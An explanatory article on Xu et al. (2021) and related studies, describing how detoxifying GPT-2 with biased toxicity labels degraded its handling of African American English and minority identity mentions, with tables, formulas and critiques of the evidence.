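# "Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" (Xu et al., 2021)

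## Toxic text, detoxification and biased labels

Detoxification is any change to a language model, its training data or its output intended to make toxic text rarer. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words before it. Developers train these models on text from the web, which contains many insults, slurs and threats, so the models produce some too. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) reported that the detoxification methods of the time also made a model worse at African American English and at text that mentions minority groups. The paper attributed this to the data from which those methods learn what counts as toxic.

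### Where the toxic text comes from

Much of the early work used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and trained on about 8 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) scored these documents with a toxicity classifier, a model that estimates how likely a text is to strike readers as rude, hateful or abusive. It counted 4.3% of them as toxic, although OpenAI had already blocked a list of offensive Reddit forums. Users of r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined, had also linked to at least 40,000 of the documents. A model trained to predict such text learns to predict the insults in it.

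RealToxicityPrompts is also the name of the paper's test. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences of web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the classifier scores each continuation from 0 to 1. The test measures the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

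GPT-2 generated 25 continuations of each prompt. When the prompt was not toxic, the most toxic continuation scored 0.51 on average, and 48% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. For toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 88%. GPT-3, more than a thousand times larger, did no better. These figures sound more alarming than the behaviour of a single reply because they reflect the worst of 25. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity rate below 3% per continuation would be enough to produce the 48%.

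Gehman and colleagues then tried to lower this number. Further training on non-toxic documents cut it from 48% to 23%. Steering the model with a toxicity classifier as it wrote cut it to 17%, but they drew only 10 continuations per prompt because this method is slow, which makes the result look better than it should. Banning a list of rude words hardly helped, leaving the number at 43%.

### Perplexity, and what detoxification should leave alone

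A model that writes nothing is never toxic, so a low toxicity score proves little on its own. Xu and colleagues describe the goal as fewer toxic generations with no loss of perplexity or generation quality on non-toxic input. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and lower is better. For a text of N tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × [ ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N ] )

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, given the tokens before it. The quantity inside the exponential is the average loss per token.

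If a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the losses (−ln p) are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is exp(1.39) = 4. Choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step would also give a perplexity of 4, and perfect prediction would give 1.

If detoxification multiplies the perplexity by r, the loss per token goes up by ln r whatever the starting point, since ln(r × PPL) = ln PPL + ln r. Going from 4 to 8 adds 0.69 per token, and so does going from 40 to 80. We can therefore use ratios to compare two kinds of text fairly, even when the model was worse at one of them from the start. The developer wants higher perplexity on toxic text, but higher perplexity on non-toxic text means the model has become worse at it, and the dispute is about which people this harms.

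### African American English and identity mentions

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar, sounds and vocabulary, spoken by millions of people in the United States. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, note that not all African Americans speak it and that not all of its speakers are African American. Its grammar differs from that of standard English but is just as regular. Habitual "be" marks a usual action, so "she be working" means that she usually works. "She working", with the copula "is" dropped, means that she is working now. Speakers can drop the copula only where other varieties allow a contraction, so "I know where she" is ungrammatical in AAE. Verbs can also lack the third-person "-s", as in "he walk".

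Tweets aren't labelled by dialect, so researchers have to infer it. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built the usual tool in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* by matching tweets to census figures for the neighbourhoods they came from. Their model learned which words are associated with which population, and it estimates how closely a tweet's language matches AAE or white-aligned English (WAE), the comparison variety in this literature. The estimate describes the tweet's language and doesn't prove the writer's race.

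A minority identity mention is a word that names a minority group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", whatever the dialect or tone of the text.

### How a comment gets its label

Classifiers learn to detect toxicity from examples that people have labelled. Researchers usually pay crowdworkers to read each comment without the conversation around it, then merge several workers' judgments into one label. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation.

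Jigsaw and Google's Counter Abuse Technology team built the most widely used classifier, the Perspective API. A user sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1. It has been free since 2017, and it supplied every toxicity score in RealToxicityPrompts. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it and found weaknesses that affect all of them. The public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to affect the discussion, but the labelling instructions accepted either. Jigsaw also normalised the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic, whereas most web text is harmless. Gehman and colleagues read a score as the probability that a text is toxic, so their 4.3% may well be too high.

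Jigsaw also retrained its toxicity classifier without publishing version numbers, so two studies that used it in different years may have used different versions. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. According to Hartmann and colleagues, this reduced the number of prompts labelled toxic by a net 49%.

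Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to check old results to some extent, but nobody will be able to score new text with it.

### Why identity words look toxic to a classifier

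A spurious correlation is a link in the training data that does not reflect what the label is meant to capture. Xu and colleagues point to two causes. Annotators misread African American English (AAE) as offensive, and people aim abuse at minorities, so the names of minority groups appear often in text labeled toxic.

In the second mechanism, a classifier learns to treat a word as a sign of toxicity because the word appears disproportionately often in toxic comments, which can happen even if every label is correct. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) at Jigsaw used 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of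 the comments in their held-out sample were toxic, and if that rate holds throughout, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). The same calculation for "Muslim" gives about 19%, twice the average.

Dixon and colleagues tested this explanation by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words to the training data. For comparison, they trained a control model with 4,620 random passages added instead. They then filled templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" with identity terms and added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. The sum fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the targeted passages and rose slightly, to 77.7, with the random ones. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. The imbalance therefore caused a good part of the bias, but most of the variation between terms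 remained after it was corrected.

### Why AAE looks toxic to a classifier

It is harder to say where the fault lies with dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card et al., 2019) gives an example in which Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although "his ass" can simply mean "him" in AAE.

They examined two sets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. The estimated probability that a tweet was AAE correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller set (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger (r = 0.35). A classifier trained on the smaller set flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of the non-offensive WAE tweets. The annotators had judged these tweets non-offensive, so the classifier went beyond their labels by using the dialect as evidence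 of offensiveness.

Sap and colleagues also ran this classifier on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, so the comparison did not depend on the dialect detector. The gap was smaller but remained, with an average probability of "offensive" of 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors.

To test the labels directly, they had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third also saw the author's likely race. Workers said an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of cases when they saw only the tweet, 33.1% when they also saw the dialect, and 30.1% when they also saw the race. They said the tweet offended them personally in 26.9%, 23.2% and 18.0% of cases, respectively. For this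 second question, only the drop from 26.9% to 18.0% was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that labels depend on what annotators know, but weaker evidence about how many labels were wrong. The instructions in both hinted conditions also told workers that certain words are harmless in AAE, and some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even then, more than two thirds of the "could offend someone" answers remained.

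Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, asked whether the problem was limited to a few datasets. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets, then ran all five classifiers on tweets by users who wrote mostly black-aligned or mostly white-aligned language. The table shows the share of tweets that each classifier put in one of its classes.

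| Who labelled the training tweets | Tweets | Class | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, with outside review | 16,849 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | 6,909 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| US crowdworkers | 24,783 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Researchers | 20,360 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowdworkers, 48% of them in Venezuela | 91,951 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

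Choosing better-informed annotators did not obviously help, since the activists' labels led to a ratio of 2. The widest gap came from a dataset that Davidson and Weber had helped build, and they suspect the way it was collected. They had searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech lexicon, some of which are common in AAE, so the search returned too many tweets in the dialect along with the abuse. The bias against AAE therefore comes from skewed sampling as well as from misreading, and the two causes are less separate than Xu and colleagues' account suggests.

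Black-aligned tweets might be flagged more often because they contain more of the words that mark abuse, so Davidson and colleagues also compared only tweets that shared a keyword. Most gaps narrowed but did not disappear. The reclaimed form of the N-word was about fifteen times as common in the black-aligned tweets. Among tweets containing it, the classifier trained on the US crowdworkers' data reversed its overall pattern and labeled a smaller share of black-aligned than white-aligned tweets as hate speech (57.8% against 64.5%), but it still labeled the black-aligned ones "offensive" more often. Davidson and colleagues concede that without true labels for both abuse and race, they cannot rule out real differences between the two sets of tweets.

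In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people rate 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. The researchers had expected them to disagree, as they should if unfamiliarity with AAE drives the mislabelling. Scores on a scale of racist beliefs also had a correlation of only 0.089 with ratings of racism in AAE posts, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The correlation was much stronger for anti-Black posts, which people with higher scores found less racist (r = −0.57).

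That study included only five AAE posts, none with a swearword, and a person's race is a poor guide to whether they know the dialect. In a second study, with 571 posts that could include vulgar words, conservative raters did find AAE posts more offensive and more racist. The evidence that annotators mislabel AAE is fairly strong, but the reason they do so is less settled than the usual explanation implies. Outsiders cannot determine the reason in Perspective's case because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were.

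Gehman and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that using Perspective to filter training data could remove text by African American authors. The resulting model could then work less well on text by non-white users.

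## What Xu and colleagues tested and found

Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters, in four ways. They compared each detoxified version with the original on AAE, on WAE and on tweets that mention minority groups. They measured how well the models predicted tweets written by people, and they asked crowdworkers to judge text the models generated.

### The training comments

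All four methods learned what counts as toxic from Civil Comments, a set of about 1.8 million comments from online forums. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers label every comment for toxicity, following the guidelines used for Perspective, and label 450,000 of the comments for the identities they mention. Overall, 8% of the comments were toxic, compared with 21% of those that mention transgender people and 28% of those that mention homosexual people. Nobody labelled the comments for dialect, so no such figure exists for AAE.

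Xu and colleagues dropped every comment that between 10% and 50% of its annotators had called toxic, because the annotators disagreed too much. A comment therefore counted as non-toxic only if more than 90% of its annotators agreed, but as toxic if a majority did. A harmless comment in AAE would be dropped if one annotator in five misread it as toxic, and kept as a toxic example if most of them did. The filtering may therefore have made the non-toxic text less varied without removing the worst errors, though Xu and colleagues did not measure this.

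### Four ways to detoxify GPT-2

**Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT)** gives a trained model a second round of training on text of one kind. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Don't Stop Pretraining* to make models better at fields such as biomedicine. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on only the non-toxic comments, hoping it would forget toxic language, since neural networks tend to lose old knowledge as they learn from new data.

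**Steering the hidden states (PPLM).** Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, left the model's weights alone and changed its internal state as it wrote. GPT-2 stores a set of numbers, H, for the text so far and consults them when it predicts the next token. A small classifier reads the model's hidden states and estimates the probability that the text is non-toxic. The method then works out in which direction to shift H to raise that probability, and takes a small step that way:

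ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ

Here g is the gradient of ln p(non-toxic | H + ΔH), α sets the step size, and γ controls how much the gradient's length affects the step. After three to ten steps, the model predicts the next token from the shifted state, and the process repeats for the following token.

Without a constraint, these steps soon produce nonsense that scores well on the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a penalty for straying from the original model's predictions, and they drew each token from a blend of the shifted and original probabilities. The method is slow, taking Gehman and colleagues 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

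**Reweighting with a second model (GeDi).** Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used a small language model to guide a larger one. They trained the guide on comments with a tag in front that marks each as toxic or non-toxic. For every candidate next token x, the guide works out how probable the text would be under each tag. If both tags are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability q that the text is non-toxic:

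q(x) = P(text + x | non-toxic) / [ P(text + x | non-toxic) + P(text + x | toxic) ]

In practice the method also adjusts for the length of the text. It then multiplies the large model's own probability by q raised to a power ω:

P_new(x) = P_GPT-2(x) × q(x)^ω / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At ω = 0 the formula gives GPT-2's original probabilities, and a larger ω increases the guide's influence. Krause and colleagues set ω to 30 by default and also removed the tokens that the guide rated worst. Xu and colleagues used GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, as the guide.

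In the filtering method, GPT-2 writes ten continuations, PPLM's classifier scores them, and the user gets the least toxic one. Filtering doesn't change the model's probabilities, so the perplexity is the same as plain GPT-2's, and Xu and colleagues could assess the method only with the human test.

### The perplexity test

The AAE tweets came from *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* by Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020). They selected 2,019 tweets of at least 15 words that the dialect model of Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had classed as AAE with at least 99.9% confidence, and paid crowdworkers to rewrite each one in standard English. In the example from their instructions, "the hubby is out kickin it for him and his brutha bday" becomes "my husband is celebrating for his and his brother's birthday", and neither version of the tweet contains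 anything rude.

The two halves of each pair mean roughly the same thing. Groenwold and colleagues had native AAE speakers check 156 pairs, and the speakers judged 90% of them equivalent. But the rewriters also had to correct punctuation and delete emoticons, so the "WAE" half is edited prose rather than what white Twitter users would have typed, and this editing accounts for part of any difference between the halves.

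Xu and colleagues used Perspective to divide the pairs into toxic and non-toxic ones. They also collected tweets containing any of 26 identity words, removed those that Perspective scored as toxic, and picked 1,000 of the rest at random. The table gives the perplexity of each model, with the increase over plain GPT-2 in brackets.

| Tweets | GPT-2 | DAPT | PPLM | GeDi (ω = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
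| Toxic WAE | 70 | 222 (×3.2) | 160 (×2.3) | 202 (×2.9) |
| Non-toxic WAE | 62 | 156 (×2.5) | 133 (×2.1) | 95 (×1.5) |
| Non-toxic AAE | 193 | 540 (×2.8) | 425 (×2.2) | 328 (×1.7) |
| Non-toxic identity mentions | 129 | 425 (×3.3) | 555 (×4.3) | 384 (×3.0) |

PPLM raised perplexity much more on identity mentions than on non-toxic WAE. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic WAE, which adds ln(133/62) = 0.76 to the loss per token. On identity mentions it multiplied perplexity by 4.3, which adds ln(555/129) = 1.46, nearly twice as much. The probability the model typically gave the correct next token therefore fell to 47% of its old value on non-toxic WAE and to 23% on identity mentions.

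All three methods also raised perplexity at least as much on harmless tweets that name a minority as on toxic tweets in WAE. PPLM raised it much more on the harmless tweets (4.3 against 2.3). This comparison is rough because the two sets of tweets differ in more than toxicity, but a method that worked as intended would have raised perplexity more on the toxic tweets.

The result for AAE is much weaker than the paper's wording suggests. Xu and colleagues call the increase on AAE "disproportionately large", which is true in perplexity points, since PPLM added 232 points on AAE and 71 on WAE. But plain GPT-2 started at 193 on AAE and 62 on WAE, so the fair comparison is in loss per token. On that measure, the increase on AAE exceeded the increase on WAE by 0.11 for DAPT, 0.10 for GeDi and only 0.03 for PPLM. Before any detoxification, loss was already 1.14 higher on the AAE half of the pairs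 than on the WAE half.

Groenwold and colleagues had seen that earlier gap in text generated by GPT-2 small. When their raters compared its continuations of paired AAE and standard English texts, 54.5% preferred the quality of the standard English continuation and 32.8% preferred the AAE one. At these settings, then, detoxification slightly increased GPT-2's already large disadvantage on AAE relative to WAE.

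### Stronger detoxification

The perplexity gap between AAE and WAE widened sharply as Xu and colleagues increased ω, GeDi's strength. With ω at 0, perplexity on AAE was 3.1 times that on WAE. As they raised ω to roughly 5, the ratio rose to 3.9, 11.1, 25.9 and finally 384.5. Between the first ratio and the last, loss per token rose by 4.8 more on AAE than on WAE, leaving the model assigning very little probability to AAE text.

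The formula explains why the ratio climbs so steeply. Taking logarithms, GeDi adds this much to the loss on a token x:

added loss = ω × ln(1/q(x)) + ln Z

Z is lower when the guide also rates the alternatives as likely to be toxic, so the effect on the writer's actual word depends on how much worse the guide rates it than the other words available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guide gives "brother" a 0.9 probability of being non-toxic and "brutha" 0.6. GeDi then divides the odds of "brutha" against "brother" by 1.5^ω. This divisor is about 1.1 at ω = 0.3, 7.6 at ω = 5, and 190,000 at the default of 30. Because ω is an exponent, a modest difference in the guide's ratings is enough to rule out "brutha" almost entirely at the default setting.

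The default ω gave almost infinite perplexities, so Xu and colleagues cut it to 0.3 for the comparison in the table. The GeDi column therefore shows results at a hundredth of the strength Krause and colleagues recommended. GeDi could still write sensible text at full strength, because perplexity rises when a model rules out the words a person happened to choose, but generating text only requires that some acceptable word remain. Krause and colleagues' raters found GeDi's text less toxic than plain GPT-2's (1.17 against 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 3) and its language slightly better (3.44 against 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 4). However, the prompts in that test came from the same kind of online comments as the guide's training data.

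### What the raters preferred

For the human test, Xu and colleagues prompted the models with the first half of each of 50 AAE and 50 WAE tweets and had them generate 30 more tokens. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each prompt with two continuations, one from plain GPT-2 and one from a detoxified model. They chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which was more topical and which was closer in style to the prompt. Three workers judged each example.

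A continuation counted as topical if it followed sensibly from the prompt, and as matching in style if it kept the prompt's tone, word choice and grammar. In the birthday example, a good continuation of either version might mention the party or the evening at home, but after the AAE version it should also stay informal. A model that shifts into the style of a comment section could match the style of the standard version but not the AAE one, even though both prompts are equally harmless.

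The raters found all the detoxified models less toxic than plain GPT-2. Filtering reduced toxicity least, because GPT-2 seldom wrote even one clean continuation of a toxic prompt in ten attempts. But more than 80% of raters found GeDi less topical than GPT-2, and every method except DAPT scored lower than GPT-2 on fluency.

Quality was again lower after AAE prompts on all three measures, with the largest drop in topicality. Raters chose GeDi's continuation as the more topical only half as often after AAE prompts as after WAE prompts. They compared each continuation with one from plain GPT-2 on the same prompt, so GPT-2's existing weakness in AAE cannot by itself explain the drop. The human test is therefore better evidence of harm to AAE than the perplexities in the table. But Xu and colleagues mention the lower ω only for the perplexity test, so the raters probably saw text generated with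 GeDi at its full strength of 30.

Xu and colleagues published continuations for only one pair of prompts, in which the writer describes walking up to a man who was disrespecting a woman. After the WAE version, PPLM's continuation stayed with the confrontation. After the AAE version, PPLM changed the subject to heaven and Michigan, DAPT changed it to wearing a dress in one's sixties, and GeDi produced "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The AAE prompt also contains a form of the N-word, which Groenwold and colleagues had told their rewriters to replace. The classifiers may have reacted to that word rather than the dialect, and the same problem could affect other prompts in the test.

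Xu and colleagues do not report which dialects the raters spoke. Raters who don't know AAE would have trouble judging whether a continuation is fluent AAE or matches the style of the prompt, and they might favour whichever continuation looked more standard. If the detoxified model usually wrote the more standard one, the test understates the harm, but readers can't check this from the published results. The sample was also small, at 50 prompts per dialect, and the paper reports no significance tests. Xu and colleagues ran no human test on tweets with identity mentions, where the perplexity results were most striking.

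### Whether biased labels are the cause

Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments, in which they expect both AAE and identity words to correlate with the toxic label. DAPT picks up this correlation directly, because its non-toxic training text contains too little AAE and too few identity words. The classifier used in PPLM and filtering learns to treat both as signs of toxicity, and so does the model that guides GeDi. Each method then steers the language model away from them.

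Xu and colleagues tested several methods to support this explanation. Retraining a model, shifting its internal state, reweighting its words and choosing among its finished outputs have little in common apart from the labelled comments, yet all of them made the model worse at handling AAE and identity mentions. If only PPLM had done so, the cause might have been the way it disturbs the hidden states. They conclude that detoxifying with biased labels causes the harm, whatever the technique, and expect other ways of controlling a model's output to cause it too.

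All of the methods were also trained on forum comments but tested on tweets. Xu and colleagues accept that this mismatch explains part of the general loss of quality. It could also explain part of the gap between dialects, since an informal AAE tweet is probably less like a typical forum comment than its more formal translation is. Training on comments might then reduce performance more on AAE even if every label were correct.

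GeDi offers some evidence against this alternative. Its guide compares toxic comments with non-toxic ones, so features common to both should largely cancel out, as Krause and colleagues point out. Yet GeDi widened the gap between AAE and WAE about as much as DAPT, which has no such safeguard. This suggests that the labels are the cause, though a guide trained on comments may also misjudge tweets because they differ from its training data.

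Xu and colleagues inferred that the labels caused the harm, but they did not test this by changing the labels to see whether the harm went away. They also did not train a model on a random sample of the comments, which would have shown how much harm the comments cause regardless of their labels. Gehman and colleagues had run a similar comparison for toxicity. When they further trained GPT-2 on toxic documents instead of non-toxic ones, the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation rose to 77%, so the choice of documents clearly affected toxicity.

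The explanation is better supported for identity mentions than for AAE. Borkan and colleagues' figures show the link between identity and toxicity in the same comments that Xu and colleagues used, and the effect on perplexity was large. For AAE, the evidence of biased labels comes from other datasets, mostly of tweets, and the effect on perplexity was small until Xu and colleagues raised ω.

The use of Perspective to pick the "non-toxic" tweets is another reason for doubt, because it could have distorted the results in either direction. The Civil Comments annotators followed Perspective's guidelines, so Perspective and the detoxified models probably share many mistakes. Harmless tweets that both would wrongly treat as toxic were left out of the test, which would make the harm look smaller than it is. But Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses hate speech that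 is only implied. Some of the tweets with identity mentions may therefore have been hostile, especially as the word list included "blacks" and "transgenders", which hostile writers may well favour. A developer would want higher perplexity on hostile tweets, so counting it as harm would overstate the problem. The code that Xu, Wallace and Pathak released also relies on Perspective for its toxicity scores, so scoring will stop working when Jigsaw closes the service.

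## Later experiments on larger models, corrected labels and reward models

Xu and colleagues left open how much of the harm came from the mismatch between forum comments and tweets, and whether correcting the labels would remove the harm. Later experiments provide evidence on both questions.

### Filtering the training data of a larger model

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, four times as many as GPT-2 medium, on C4, a cleaned set of about 365 million web documents. They also trained three models from scratch, each on a version of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents respectively. Only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or more, so even the mildest filter removed mostly text that Perspective rated as probably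 harmless.

This design avoids the mismatch between comments and tweets, because all four models were trained on the same kind of web text. The amount of text is also unlikely to matter much. Each model trained on about 77 million sequences (300,000 steps of 256 sequences each), which is roughly one pass through the 78 million documents in the smallest set. The models differ mainly in which documents passed the Perspective filter.

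Welbl's team also tested PPLM and an output filter. The model wrote up to four continuations, and the filter returned the first that a classifier trained on Civil Comments scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The original model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for 44% of the non-toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The strictest filtering of the training data cut this to 17%, the output filter cut it to 5%, and combining both with PPLM cut it to 1%.

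The strictest training filter raised the loss per token by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.90 on the most toxic ones, as a developer would want. DAPT was much less selective in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, where it added 0.92 on non-toxic WAE and 1.15 on toxic WAE. But the filter still made the model worse at predicting web text in general, so that it did only about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters.

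To see which groups filtering affected most, Welbl and colleagues compared each filtered model's loss with the original's on the same text. For dialect, they used tweets that the model of Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had classed as AAE or WAE with more than 80% confidence. The WAE tweets were real, unlike the rewrites in Xu's test. The original model's loss was 5.53 on AAE and 4.77 on WAE, and filtering raised the loss more on AAE than on WAE.

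For gender and ethnicity, they used sentences from Wikipedia. The original model had almost the same loss on sentences about actresses and actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. Sentences about Hispanic Americans started with a lower loss than those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), yet filtering harmed Hispanic Americans more than any other ethnic group. Filtering therefore did more than deepen the model's existing weaknesses. The paper shows these increases only in a chart, so it is better evidence of their direction than of their size.

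### What the human raters found

Raters in the DeepMind study found almost no loss of quality, whereas those in Xu's experiment had found detoxified text less topical, and usually less fluent, than GPT-2's. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepMind's original model scored 0.92 for consistency with the prompt in topic and style, compared with 0.90 with the strictest training filter and 0.94 with all three methods combined. Scores for grammar and comprehensibility stayed at 0.97 or 0.98.

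Different prompts account for part of the disagreement. Welbl and colleagues took theirs from RealToxicityPrompts and reported no quality ratings for AAE prompts, so they never repeated the comparison in which Xu and colleagues had found the largest drop. Xu's raters also chose between two continuations, which can reveal a small difference, while Welbl's raters graded each text separately and gave nearly all of them top marks.

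The DeepMind study did not test GeDi, which most raters in the earlier study had found less topical than GPT-2. But both studies tested PPLM, so differences in method matter less. DeepMind's raters scored PPLM's text at least as high as the original model's on all three measures. One reason may be that the researchers had already discarded PPLM's most repetitive outputs.

Human ratings also differed from Perspective's scores on dialect. When the researchers used tweets as prompts, Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of AAE prompts and 59% of WAE prompts. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, the figures were 22% and 14%. Human raters gave the original model's continuations an average toxicity of 0.11 after AAE prompts and 0.10 after WAE prompts. For the filtered model, the averages were 0.02 and 0.04. The human ratings provide no evidence for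 the gap in Perspective's scores, but with only 100 continuations per condition and standard errors of up to 0.04, the test could have missed a modest difference.

Perspective's mistakes became more visible as filtering made the text less toxic. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the original model and 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. Filtering had probably removed much of the real abuse, so identity mentions made up more of what Perspective still flagged. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. A developer who kept trying to lower the score would increasingly be removing harmless mentions of gay people.

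### Why a small rise in loss can hide a large bias

Output filtering had no place in Xu's perplexity test, but Welbl and colleagues found a way to measure its effect on loss. They calculated the probability that a text gets past the filter and reaches the user. Suppose the filter accepts a draft x with probability c(x), which is never below some minimum ε, and the model writes a new draft after each rejection. The probability of delivering x is then

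P_filtered(x) = P(x) × c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance rate over all drafts. Since c(x) is at least ε and Z is at most 1, P_filtered(x) is at least ε × P(x). Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives

new loss per token ≤ old loss per token − (1/n) × ln ε

If the filter accepts at least 1% of drafts of every kind (ε = 0.01) and a text has 100 tokens, the loss per token can rise by at most 4.605/100 = 0.046, which increases perplexity by less than 5%.

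If one draft in ten mentions a certain group, and the filter rejects 99% of these drafts and accepts all others, then Z is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 = 0.901. The share of delivered texts that mention the group is 0.001/0.901, or about one in 900. Mentions of the group have almost disappeared from the output, but the loss on text about it has risen by only 0.045 per token. The rise is small because the filter lowers the probability of the whole text once, and the per-token loss averages that change over 100 tokens.

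A large gap in loss is therefore evidence of bias, but a small gap does not show that bias is low. The proof covers only output filters, but a model trained perfectly on the texts that such a filter accepts would have the same bias and the same small gap, so the researchers advise equal caution about filtered training data. The same caution applies to the perplexities in Xu's paper, where the small extra loss on AAE at ordinary settings does not contradict the larger drop in quality that raters noticed after AAE prompts.

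### Correcting the labels

If biased labels cause the harm, a developer could either train the classifier to ignore dialect or correct the labels. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap et al., 2021) compared these options on 86,000 tweets from the larger of the two datasets in which Sap's team had earlier found dialect bias.

For debiased training, the researchers trained the classifier alongside a second model whose only input was each tweet's estimated dialect. The second model accounted for whatever dialect could predict, so training pushed the classifier less toward learning it. The researchers then discarded the second model. For data selection, they kept only a third of the tweets. AFLite dropped tweets that very simple classifiers labeled correctly, and another method kept those that were hard for the main classifier.

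"Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection" (Zhou et al., 2021) corrected labels by giving GPT-3 four example translations and having it rewrite AAE tweets in WAE. For example, "forget about yo ass" became "forget about you". If a classifier judged the translation of a tweet labeled toxic to be non-toxic, the original tweet was relabeled non-toxic. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE labels, or 12%.

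The table shows how often each resulting classifier flagged non-toxic AAE tweets. The last column is the share of tweets flagged for African American authors minus the share for white authors, measured on a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race.

| Training data or method | False positives on AAE | Racial gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 5.1 |
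| Random third of the tweets | 16.7% | 5.0 |
| Third chosen by AFLite | 16.8% | 4.3 |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 3.7 |

Debiased training barely helped. Keeping only the hardest third of the training data reduced false positives on AAE but did not change the racial gap. It helped more with non-offensive mentions of identity, reducing false positives on tweets containing them from 10.2% to 6.3%. Correcting labels did best on both measures in the table, but three quarters of the false positives and two thirds of the racial gap remained. The researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84%. They warn against using this method in practice, partly because it relied on GPT-3, which had probably seen little AAE.

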